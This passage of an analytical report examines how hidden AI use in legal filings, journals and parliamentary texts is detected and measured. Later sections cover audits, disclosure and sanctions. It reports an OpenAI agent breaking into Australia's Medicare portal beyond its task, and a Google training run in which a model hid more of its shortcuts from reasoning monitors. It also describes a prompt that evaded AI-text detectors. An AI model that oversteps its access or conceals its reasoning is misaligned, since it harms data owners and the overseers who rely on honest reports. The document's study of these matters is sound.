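| Traces that someone finds | 50%, or 500 | 4%, or 40 |
| Findings that become public | 40%, or 200 | 25%, or 10 |

The courts would have 20 times as many known cases as the journals, with exactly the same amount of hidden use.

Estimating hidden use from known cases is much harder, because it means dividing by three probabilities that nobody has measured. With the correct probabilities, the ten journal cases would imply 10,000 hidden uses. If each guess at a probability were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000.

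Trends are just as hard to interpret. If AI use doubled while better models cut the chance of it leaving a trace to a third of what it was, the number of known cases would fall by a third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools were the main reason for this year's fall in court cases. If so, lawyers are filing fewer invented citations, but they may be using AI more than ever.

In a LexBlog article, Clio, a company that sells legal software, compares about 955 known US cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio concedes that some bad citations go undetected and that the 40 million include all the cases in which nobody used AI. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how often a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot files an invented citation.

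### Careful users leave little to find

A lawyer who looks up every case an LLM suggests and deletes the ones that do not exist leaves none of the fake citations that exposed Schwartz in *Mata*. Someone who knew about lawyers' AI use only from the register would therefore think it always went wrong.

A simple change to the prompt can be enough to evade a weak detector. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a Stanford dissertation (Liang, 2026), describes a test of seven widely used detectors on college admission essays that ChatGPT had written with its GPT-3.5 model. The best detection rate was 100 percent, but it fell to 13 percent when the researchers told ChatGPT to "elevate the provided text by employing literary language". A similar prompt asking for technical language cut the best rate for scientific abstracts from 68 to 28 percent. Today's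 best detectors are much harder to fool, but people who know how to disguise AI text will still make up a smaller share of known cases than of all users.

### Uncontested cases get less scrutiny

An invented citation in a court filing is most likely to be discovered when an opponent answers the filing, but many complaints are never answered. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts, and used features of the wording to flag those that an LLM had probably helped to write. Among closed cases whose complaints were not written on a standard court form, 47.8 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0 percent of the unflagged ones.

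The flagged complaints also cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. So the complaints with more citations to check were also more likely to end early. Some were still read, since a defendant can ask a court to dismiss a case before answering the complaint. But a judge who dismisses a complaint for lack of jurisdiction does not need to look up the cases it cites.

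Opponents who do answer now have another reason to check the citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 over a brief with invented citations. According to the LexBlog article, the court also refused to award the opposing side legal fees, because that side should have caught the errors.

### Cases without a written decision

Charlotin's register covers only cases that a court wrote about, and some barely qualify. The entry for a May 2023 case in Manchester relies on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and it is unclear whether the judge made any formal decision. While Pfefferkorn was studying the register in October 2025, the press reported that judges had grilled an attorney about hallucinations at a hearing. Pfefferkorn left the case out because there was no written opinion yet.

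The contents of a list also depend on which courts publish their decisions. Lee, the barrister who keeps the British list, provisionally classified its 100 entries by court. Employment tribunals account for 24 percent and the County Court for 5 percent, although the County Court hears most civil claims in England and Wales. Employment tribunals publish their decisions online, while most County Court judgments are never published. Tribunals also see many people without lawyers, so publication is probably only part of the explanation.

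Sometimes opposing lawyers resolve the problem privately. The LexBlog article describes a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in an opponent's brief and told him rather than the judge. About a week later he refiled the brief with correct citations and no acknowledgement. The story is second-hand and names nobody. In such a case, the court file would contain both versions of the brief but, like a silently corrected journal article, no mention of AI. *Flycatcher* began with a similar private warning and became public only because the lawyer who received the warning did nothing.

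Nobody knows how common such arrangements are. Both sides have reasons to prefer them, since one avoids a sanction and the other avoids a dispute that might delay the case. Firms on good terms with their opponents probably benefit most.

### Small firms and people without lawyers

In Pfefferkorn's sample of US court cases, 90 percent of the firms and public offices had 25 lawyers or fewer. Judging whether small firms are more careless requires knowing their share of the profession. Pfefferkorn gives no figure but describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". The American Bar Foundation's 2005 count allows a rough comparison, though it is old and its size bands do not quite match Pfefferkorn's.

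| Size of practice | Share of practices in Pfefferkorn's cases | Share of lawyers in private practice, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 50% | 49% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers (2 to 20 in the 2005 count) | 40% | 26% |
| Up to 100 lawyers | 3% | 10% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 5% | 16% |

Lawyers who work alone appear in the discovered cases about as often as their numbers would predict. Firms of 2 to 25 lawyers appear about one and a half times as often as expected, and firms with more than 100 lawyers appear about a third as often as expected. The difference is real but much smaller than the 90 percent figure suggests.

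Part of what remains may have nothing to do with care, because many lawyers at large firms work on contracts and mergers and rarely file anything in court.

People without lawyers are more clearly over-represented. They filed 16.9 percent of US federal civil cases after ChatGPT's release, by Cohen-Sasson's count, but account for 59 percent of the register's US entries. The register also covers state courts, where more people go without a lawyer, so comparing these figures overstates the gap. In the British list, Lee attributes 64 percent of entries to people without lawyers and 18 percent to lawyers and their firms.

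### Suspicion falls unevenly on writers

When there is no invented source to look up, a case starts with someone's suspicion about the prose. Judging text by its prose can go badly wrong. In Liang's study, seven detectors wrongly classed more than half of a set of English test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

To test whether vocabulary was the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT revise the word choices in the non-native essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. The detectors flagged predictable wording as AI-written, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

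The tests date from 2023, and later studies of Pangram have mostly found no such bias. But teachers and readers still use older tools and their own hunches. If one group of writers is falsely suspected more often, it will make up a larger share of the accused than of actual AI users. This affects court cases less, because a judge can confirm that a citation is fake no matter who wrote the brief. Disputes over fiction, like the one over Jamir Nazir's story, rarely end in proof, so most of the record there consists of accusations.

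### Why discovery seems to speed up

Discovery lags are also misleading. A list compiled at the end of 2026 can include a brief from November 2026 only if somebody found the problem within weeks, while the problem in a 2023 brief could have taken three years to find. The recent cases on the list will therefore have short lags even if people have not become quicker at finding problems.

Suppose that in each year from 2023 to 2026 people release 100 works with hidden AI use, all of which someone will eventually find. People find 25 of them in the year of release, 25 a year later, 25 two years later and the last 25 three years later. Nothing about this changes over time. At the end of 2026, the record looks like this:

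| Year of release | Same year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later | Known cases | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 1.5 years |
| 2024 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – | 75 | 1 year |
| 2025 | 25 | 25 | – | – | 50 | 0.5 years |
| 2026 | 25 | – | – | – | 25 | 0 years |

The average lag seems to fall from 18 months to nothing, and hidden use seems to fall by three quarters. Neither has changed.

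Sorting the same cases by year of discovery creates the opposite illusion, that discovery is getting slower. The cases discovered in 2023 all have a lag of zero, because chatbots had only just become popular and there were no older works to find. The cases discovered in 2026 involve works from 2023 through 2026 and have an average lag of 1.5 years.

A fairer method is to compare the cases found within the same amount of time after release for every year. In the table, 25 cases are found in the year of release every time, which correctly shows no change. The discovery lag was 85 days in *Mata* and nine days for Sullivan & Cromwell's motion of April 2026. Both lags are short enough for a list made in December 2026 to include the cases, so the cut-off does not explain the difference between them. But other briefs from April 2026 may have problems that nobody has noticed yet, and they would raise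 the average lag.

Researchers can correct for unfinished cases when they know how many there are. Shivantha and colleagues had a list of all 891 papers they had complained about, so they could allow for those still waiting for a decision. Researchers can't correct for undiscovered AI use in the same way, because nobody has a list of it.

The cut-off may also explain part of Cohen-Sasson's finding that flagged complaints end earlier. The comparison covers only closed cases, so it leaves out the many recent cases that are still open and includes only those that ended quickly. This affects flagged complaints more because their share rose steeply from 2023 to 2025, making them newer on average. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem of open cases. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter, after the same amount of time, would show how much of the gap the cut-off explains.

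### Estimating use without identifying users

Prevalence estimates avoid most of these problems because they do not depend on anyone finding individual cases. Researchers measure how far the wording of a large body of texts has moved from what people wrote before ChatGPT.

A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which the dissertation includes as a chapter, applied this to 1.12 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Nature group of journals. The researchers treated the sentences in a set of papers as a mixture of human and LLM-modified ones. If a word appears in a share p of human sentences, a share q of LLM sentences and a share f of the sentences actually published, the share of LLM-modified sentences is

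α = (f − p) / (q − p).

This is the same correction as for a detector's false flags, with a word in place of the detector. Suppose that a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of LLM sentences, and that 3 percent of newly published sentences contain it. Then α is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20 percent. A single word's popularity can change for other reasons, so the researchers combined many words and chose the α that best fitted them all. An earlier study in the dissertation tested the method on mixtures of human and LLM-written peer reviews, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share.

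By September 2024, the estimated share of LLM-modified sentences in computer science abstracts had reached 22.5 percent. If authors typically had an LLM rewrite only part of an abstract, the share of abstracts containing some LLM-modified text was higher.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words that became unusually common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, and compared the number of abstracts containing them with the number that earlier trends would predict. By their estimate, LLMs probably affected at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024. To illustrate with made-up figures, they would get that minimum if the trend predicted that 5 percent of abstracts would contain at least one word from a given set, and 18.5 percent did. The true share is likely to be higher, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding any of those words. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the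 estimate rises to about 20 percent for some countries and fields, and to about 40 percent for some combinations of the two.

These methods need updating as models change. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) followed arXiv papers up to early 2026 and found that "delve" and "intricate", once the best-known signs of ChatGPT, are rare in the output of newer models. "Via" and "beyond" have become more common in titles, and "the" and "of" less common in abstracts. "Together" first became rarer and then more common, probably because older and newer models differ in how often they use it. A researcher who still counted "delve" would mistake a switch to newer models for a decline in AI use.

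To allow for this, Geng and colleagues had several generations of models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022, then estimated which mixture of human and model styles best explained the word frequencies in new papers. The share of text resembling GPT-3.5's style rose and then fell. They used word counts instead of a trained classifier because the classifiers they tried, which had to tell several models apart, mistook about 20 percent or more of human abstracts for LLM text.

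### Complaints and parliamentary texts

Cohen-Sasson used about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025 to measure the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, which was 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent after it. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints by self-represented people in civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on statutes, the categories where that share rose most.

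The study scored each complaint on three features associated with LLM prose: sentences of similar length, words that LLMs favour, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the study subtracted the share of high scores before ChatGPT from the share afterwards. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points for those on a standard form, which leaves less room for a chatbot's prose. For the freely written complaints, the difference was 15.4 points with a looser threshold for a high score and 10.3 points with a stricter one.

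Subtracting the old share removes false alarms but does not account for the AI-written complaints that the score missed. If an AI-written complaint were 50 percentage points more likely to get a high score than a human one, the 13.9 points would mean that AI had written about 28 percent of complaints, but nobody knows the real difference. The measure also rose in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because almost anything that grew steadily from 2023 to 2025 would show the same pattern.

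Another study used Pangram instead of counting words. The Decoder reported that the researchers took 1,600 random federal complaints. Pangram flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1.0 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18.0 percent from early 2026. These percentages fit a sample of about 200 complaints per period, so the early 2026 rate could easily be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent. The average for 2023 to 2025 is 5 percent, well below Cohen-Sasson's figure, but the two studies used different measures, and Cohen-Sasson chose types of case in which self-representation had grown most.

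Neither study proves that AI caused the rise in lawsuits without lawyers. The Decoder noted that such filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, almost entirely because of petitions against the federal immigration agency. AI may have helped people write them, but something about immigration cases must also have changed.

In parliaments, for example, estimated AI use is rising and almost nobody checks for it. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements to the British parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They took 1,400 pre-ChatGPT texts from each country, had an LLM summarise each one, and had LLMs write new texts from the summaries. They then trained a simple classifier that gives each word and pair of words a weight and adds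 up the weights, so anyone can see why it flagged a text.

Judging each text as a whole, the classifier flagged 0.13 percent of British statements from 2021 and 2.1 percent of those from the first four months of 2026. In Sweden the share rose from 0.03 percent in the 2021–22 session to 6.5 percent in 2025–26. The earliest figure in each country represents a single text, flagged in error. When the researchers counted any text with at least one flagged paragraph, the latest shares were 15.5 percent in Britain and 9.4 percent in Sweden, but the classifier also flagged 2.4 percent of the earliest British texts and 1.0 percent of the earliest Swedish ones.

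Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", checked the results by hand, and found no disclosure of AI use. They call this an "egregious violation" of guidelines but note that the guidelines are not binding. The description seems too strong, since no rule required these politicians to disclose anything.

The estimates are easier to compare side by side, because they measure different things:

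| Texts | Period | Estimate | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% | Sentences that an LLM modified |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Abstracts that an LLM affected |
| Self-represented US complaints in two types of case, without a form | Since ChatGPT's release | 13.9% | Increase in high-scoring complaints |
| Random US federal complaints | Early 2026 | 18.0% | Complaints that Pangram flagged |
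| British parliamentary statements | January to April 2026 | 2.1% | Whole texts that the classifier flagged |
| Swedish parliamentary motions | 2025–26 session | 6.5% | Whole texts that the classifier flagged |

### Declared and estimated use in journals

In science, researchers can compare these estimates with what authors declare. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies allowed AI but required authors to declare it. Only 27 banned it.

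A search of the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76, about one in a thousand, that declared AI use in their methods or acknowledgements sections. The declaration rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI content in papers was about 40 times as high, which implies roughly 17 percent.

The 40-to-1 ratio is approximate. It divides an estimated share of AI content by a share of papers, and the estimate does not separate light polishing from wholesale writing. A few journals ask authors to declare AI use in a cover letter or submission form, and a search of published papers would miss those declarations. The full texts also came disproportionately from open-access publishers, where He and Bu found more AI content. But none of these problems could plausibly account for a gap that large.

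AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. About two thirds of the papers that declared AI use were in journals with a policy, and 70 percent of journals had one, so policies seem to have had little effect on whether authors declared AI use. The share of all papers published in those journals would be a better comparison, though. He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers submitted months earlier. By October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, so a later study might find more declarations.

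He and Bu suggest that some authors do not know the rules or are unsure how much AI use they have to declare, and that others, like some JAMA authors, fear a biased review.

### Known and estimated use in biomedical papers

Biomedicine has the best figures for both known and estimated AI use. PubMed added about 1.5 million abstracts in 2024. If LLMs affected at least 13.5 percent of them, that is at least 200,000 abstracts.

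Glynn's first 768 examples of suspected undeclared use cover several years and all subjects. Even if all of them were biomedical papers from 2024, they would be about one in 260 of the estimated total. Adding the 2,810 papers with fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found in a little over three years brings the known share to less than 2 percent, which is still too high because most of those papers are from other years.

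Not all of the other 98 percent are undiscovered misconduct. Using AI is not itself an error, and it does not breach most journals' rules. He and Bu found that 96.8 percent of the journals that require a declaration allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. Some of the 200,000 abstracts will come from sound papers whose English an LLM corrected. Doing this without declaring it breaks the rules of some journals, but not of those that have no policy or exempt copy-editing.

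Serious errors seem to be much rarer than AI use. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in 0.22 percent of biomedical papers from 2025. LLM use is estimated at 13.5 percent or more, so there is about one paper with a detectable fabricated reference for every 60 that involved an LLM. The audit's count is a minimum, and neither figure includes other kinds of error, such as a plausible but wrong summary of earlier research.

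## Lessons for monitoring AI use in sensitive settings

In biomedicine, about 60 papers involved an LLM for every one with a detectable invented reference. A court, hospital, regulator or ministry that waits for such errors to surface will learn little about where its staff use AI. It needs to know both whether someone used AI on a document and whether the document is right, and the second is much easier to check. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from courts, journals and publishers, so applying it to a hospital's letters or a ministry's decisions is partly guesswork.

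### Looking up sources before release

The easiest measure is to look up every source, quotation and named person before a document goes out. Judge Wingate's new rule, that staff must attach a printout of every cited case to the draft, is a good version of this. It is better than having staff tick a box, because they cannot print a case that does not exist. The rule would have caught *Cousins*, but not the invented plaintiffs, whom someone had to check against the court's docket.

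A good database helps only if people check it. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Michigan immigration case in which federal government lawyers cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 appeals decision. In July 2026 the judge looked it up, found a commercial arbitration dispute instead, and concluded that generative AI had probably produced the citation. Written policies also help only if people follow them, as Sullivan & Cromwell learned.

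This measure is well supported for catching citations to sources that do not exist. One search per citation would have exposed the fakes in *Mata* before the firm filed the brief. It is less well supported for errors like those in Judge Neals's opinion, which mostly cited real cases but got them wrong. To catch those, the drafter could attach the passage relied on as well as the first page, so that a second person can check the draft against it without repeating the research.

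### Someone has to be responsible for looking

A court filing is usually read by someone looking for faults, but a discharge letter, a licensing decision or a briefing for a minister may never be. The summer reading list shows what can happen without that scrutiny. The Chicago Sun-Times assumed that King Features had checked the supplement, King Features relied on a freelancer, and the freelancer had not checked the chatbot's output. An organisation should write down who has to check each kind of document that nobody is likely to contest.

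Making a named person responsible for a document is not enough if that person signs it without checking it. Peter LoDuca signed the brief in *Mata* without looking up a case, and local counsel did much the same in *Withers*. Courts have begun to make such lawyers pay. In the Oregon case where lawyers deleted fake citations but kept the claims that relied on them, the judge also found that local counsel had failed to "meaningfully participate", according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Local counsel had to pay 15 percent of the other side's costs for that round of briefs, more than $14,000.

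These cases are good evidence that checks do not get done when nobody is responsible for them. There is much weaker evidence that assigning someone solves the problem. A named checker who lacks time, database access or the authority to stop a release will probably sign off without checking, as LoDuca did.

### Random audits

Complaints only cover documents that somebody wants to challenge. The audit of biomedical papers is probably the best evidence for checking documents at random, because it found in one pass what ordinary readers had mostly missed for up to three years.

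The number of checks depends on how common faults are. If a share p of documents contains a fault and an auditor draws n of them at random, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 percent, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). With a fault rate of 2 percent that is 2.996/0.0202, or 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 documents. Rarer faults take many more checks:

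| Share of documents with a fault | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2.59% (invented references in language-processing papers, 2025) | 115 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.22% (invented references in biomedical papers, 2025) | 1,361 |

An auditor can use the same formula to interpret a clean result. If 300 random checks find no faults, the fault rate is probably below about 1 percent, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be less than 5 percent. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.) In a ministry that sends 50,000 letters a year, a rate just under 1 percent could still mean almost 500 faulty letters.

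An audit of 149 documents is too small to measure the fault rate precisely. If 2 percent of documents had faults, the audit would find about three, and that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 6 percent. An audit of this size can show that there is a problem, but estimating how common it is takes a larger sample.

These figures assume that the auditor draws from the complete list of documents, including the routine ones, and recognises every fault. If auditors catch only half of the faults, a 2 percent rate appears to be 1 percent, and they need 299 checks instead of 149. Even 300 checks that found no faults would then only put the true rate below about 2 percent. The audit also finds errors, not AI use, so a letter that a chatbot wrote and a careful clerk corrected will pass. An organisation that wants to know how much AI its staff use needs a prevalence estimate as well.

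### Planting faults to test the checkers

An organisation can estimate how many faults its checkers miss by planting known faults in the material they check. ICML did something similar when it hid phrases in papers. Suppose a hospital adds 20 letters with deliberate errors to the audit pile and the auditors find 15, a catch rate of about 75 percent. If they also find 30 real faults, the pile probably contained about 40 of them. With only 20 planted letters, the catch rate could be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent, so the real total could be between 33 and 59.

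Detection software needs a similar test. Courts and ministries are well placed to run one because their archives hold many documents from before ChatGPT, and any of these that a detector flags is a false alarm. The NeurIPS organisers ran this test on old papers before rejecting anyone, but *Granta* asked Claude about a single suspect story and had nothing to compare the answer with.

The ICML test is the best support for planting, since it proved LLM use without needing a confession. But it covered only one conference, and the later survey suggests that it caught about one rule-breaker in six. Planted material can also mislead people. One NeurIPS reviewer blamed a paper's authors for text the organisers had hidden in it. Staff should know that tests happen, though not necessarily when, and planted errors should only go into copies that cannot be released by accident. Accidental release is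 a realistic worry, since both federal judges in July 2025 said that their staff had posted drafts nobody had reviewed.

### Originals, drafts and prompts

Wingate's first order stayed in the case file only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a motion, and some chatbot phrases that journals silently removed are recorded only in outsiders' notes. In both cases, the institution responsible for the document had removed the evidence from view. An organisation should therefore keep every version it releases and mark each replaced version with the date and reason. The support for this recommendation is strong, and storage costs almost nothing.

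Drafts help the writer more than the investigator. They were the main evidence that cleared the winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes, and Mia Ballard's manuscript from before the edit could have supported or undermined her account.

Courts may soon expect people to have kept their prompts too. In June 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the plaintiff in a lawsuit against Shell to hand over the prompts that its expert used to prepare a report. UIC Law Library reports that the court saw no difference in principle between prompts and the formulas or code that experts routinely disclose. The order was on hold in July because of an objection. Keeping prompts would be a burden for hospitals, because some will contain patients' details and will need the same protection as medical records.

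### What to do with a flag

When faults are rare, most flags are wrong, as nine out of ten were in the audit of language-processing papers. A person therefore has to check each flag before the author faces any consequences.

Rereading a text is nearly useless for checking whether AI wrote it. Suvanto and colleagues cite studies in which people told LLM text from human text correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Reviewers have to look for evidence outside the wording, such as cited sources that do not exist, a version history or the author's own explanation. When the stakes are high, Suvanto and colleagues also recommend detectors whose reasons a person can inspect, which would give a suspected author something specific to answer.

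A right to reply is partly a matter of fairness. Suvanto and colleagues point to research linking false accusations to damaged academic careers and severe stress. Replies can also supply facts that no detector could establish. Some authors, for example, showed Springer Nature where a false reference had come from and that the rest of the paper was sound. The Supreme Court of Florida's rule on false citations allows sanctions only after the signer has had notice and a chance to be heard. NeurIPS gave 123 authors a chance to reply and refused it to 178 others. Nobody has measured how many wrong decisions a right of reply prevents, so the support for it is weaker than for checking flags.

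### Dates for every step: the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As in the other cases, the people who knew about a problem were slow to tell those who needed to know, though here the problem was not hidden AI use in a document. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

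The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

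| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | About 19 September | 92 |

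Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The 92 days consisted of three delays: up to 54 days to find the incident, 29 to report it and nine for the news to travel through the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for the daily check.

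Each delay has a different remedy. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over what it described as billions of agent runs, which required records of them. A rule that gave companies three days to report an incident after finding it would have saved about 26 of the 92 days, but none of the first 54. It might even lengthen the first delay, because companies could reduce what they have to report by looking less hard for incidents.

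The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran with other agencies, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government's procedures, which suited malicious attacks better than an incident like this. It recommended considering mandatory reporting within a fixed time. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). OpenAI had already apologised, conceding in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better".

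This is a single incident, but it is unusually well documented. A court or hospital could keep the same kind of log for its own documents, recording when each one was released, first doubted, reported to the person responsible, ruled on and corrected. It would then know whether it has trouble noticing faults or acting on them.

### People lose trust by disclosing

Asking staff is the simplest way to learn where they use AI, but they have reasons not to answer. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), a series of experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less than people who do not. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust fell by 16 percent when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients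 trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less.

The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Making disclosure compulsory did not remove it either. The one result in favour of honesty is that people were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

Whether honesty pays therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that disclosing costs a person an amount of trust d, that exposure costs e, and that the chance of exposure is q. Someone who cares only about trust does better by keeping quiet whenever

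q × e < d, or q < d/e.

If exposure is twice as harmful to the user as disclosure, staying silent is in the user's interest as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. At the ICML test's rate of about one in six, exposure would have to be more than six times as harmful as disclosure before disclosing was in the user's interest.

The experiments measured how others react to disclosure, not how many people stay silent because of those reactions. But examples of nondisclosure are easy to find. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label documents made with AI and name the tool and version. Suvanto and colleagues report that such disclosure is largely missing from official parliamentary texts. Advice seems to have very little effect when no one checks whether it is followed.

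Random audits help because they raise the chance of discovery for everybody. An organisation could try to reduce the penalty for disclosure by having staff declare AI use in an internal register instead of on the document. This would only work if the people who read the register do not also decide on promotions, and it would be a poor substitute where patients or litigants have a right to know. The idea is only inferred from the experiments, so an organisation should try it on a small scale first.

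### A penalty on admitting shortcuts

Google (October 2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported a comparable problem in training an AI model. One training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

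When the penalty falls on admissions, they become a worse guide to what is going on, both for people and for the model. But training adjusts the model directly towards outputs that avoid the penalty, and the model need not fear anything or decide to hide anything. A person knows the rule, may agree with it and can choose to stop using AI. People also respond to things that this training run did not include, such as a promise of leniency or the prospect of an audit. The training result also comes from one accident, not a planned comparison.

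If a ministry punishes declared misuse and declarations then fall, it needs a random audit to tell whether misuse has become rarer or better hidden. Google's figures support this warning, but they are not a sound basis for predicting how many clerks or doctors would stop declaring misuse under a strict rule.

### What courts have tried

Courts have the most experience with remedies. Since 15 June 2026, Florida has required anyone who signs a court filing to vouch for its citations, whether or not they used AI. The Supreme Court of Florida said it wanted one statewide rule to replace a patchwork of local orders, and it applied the rule to people without lawyers too. Signers don't have to disclose AI use, so the rule avoids the trust penalty. However, the courts learn nothing about AI use that produces no errors. That may be acceptable for a court, but probably not for a hospital that wants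 to know which of its tools affect patients.

American sanctions have become much harsher. In Alabama, a federal court suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months, and he and his firm had to pay more than $47,000 in fees. Another Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000, and the court recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. Yet UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026, over twice the previous year's quarterly average. Charlotin's worldwide count fell over the next two quarters. Neither trend is strong evidence of whether sanctions deter lawyers, because lawyers' use of AI and the quality of the models were changing at the same time.

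The sanctions are also unpredictable. In one week of July 2026, a bankruptcy judge in Texas ordered a lawyer and his clients to pay nearly $30,000 over invented authorities. The Michigan judge who could not find *Taylor v. Hott* imposed no sanction on the government's lawyers, and an appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who had counted "an astonishing number" of bad citations. Some of this variation is reasonable because, as the UNC Law Library notes, courts consider how the person behaved and how widespread the errors were. But lawyers cannot easily tell how much another hour of checking is worth.

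Some judges have been more lenient with lawyers who admitted fault quickly, or said they would have been. This may be why Sullivan & Cromwell took two days to name the cause while Schwartz took 71, although a large firm with a reputation to protect had other reasons to hurry. Because the leniency comes only after an opponent or judge has found the fault, it gives lawyers a reason to confess quickly once caught, but not to come forward before then. None of the eleven cases compared earlier began with a voluntary admission.

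An organisation that wants to hear about errors early could waive the penalty for any fault that its author reports before someone else finds it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an Australian review that suggests similar protection for AI companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The protection would be modelled on existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The review also asks officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches. The two proposals are compatible if the penalties apply to breaches that companies conceal rather than those they report.

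Florida could test whether its rule works by having court staff check random samples of filings from before and after 15 June, since the earlier filings are still on the docket. If the share of filings with invented citations had dropped from 2 percent to 1 percent, staff would need about 2,300 filings from each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. They would also need samples from a state that did not change its rules, because better AI models alone might have halved the rate.
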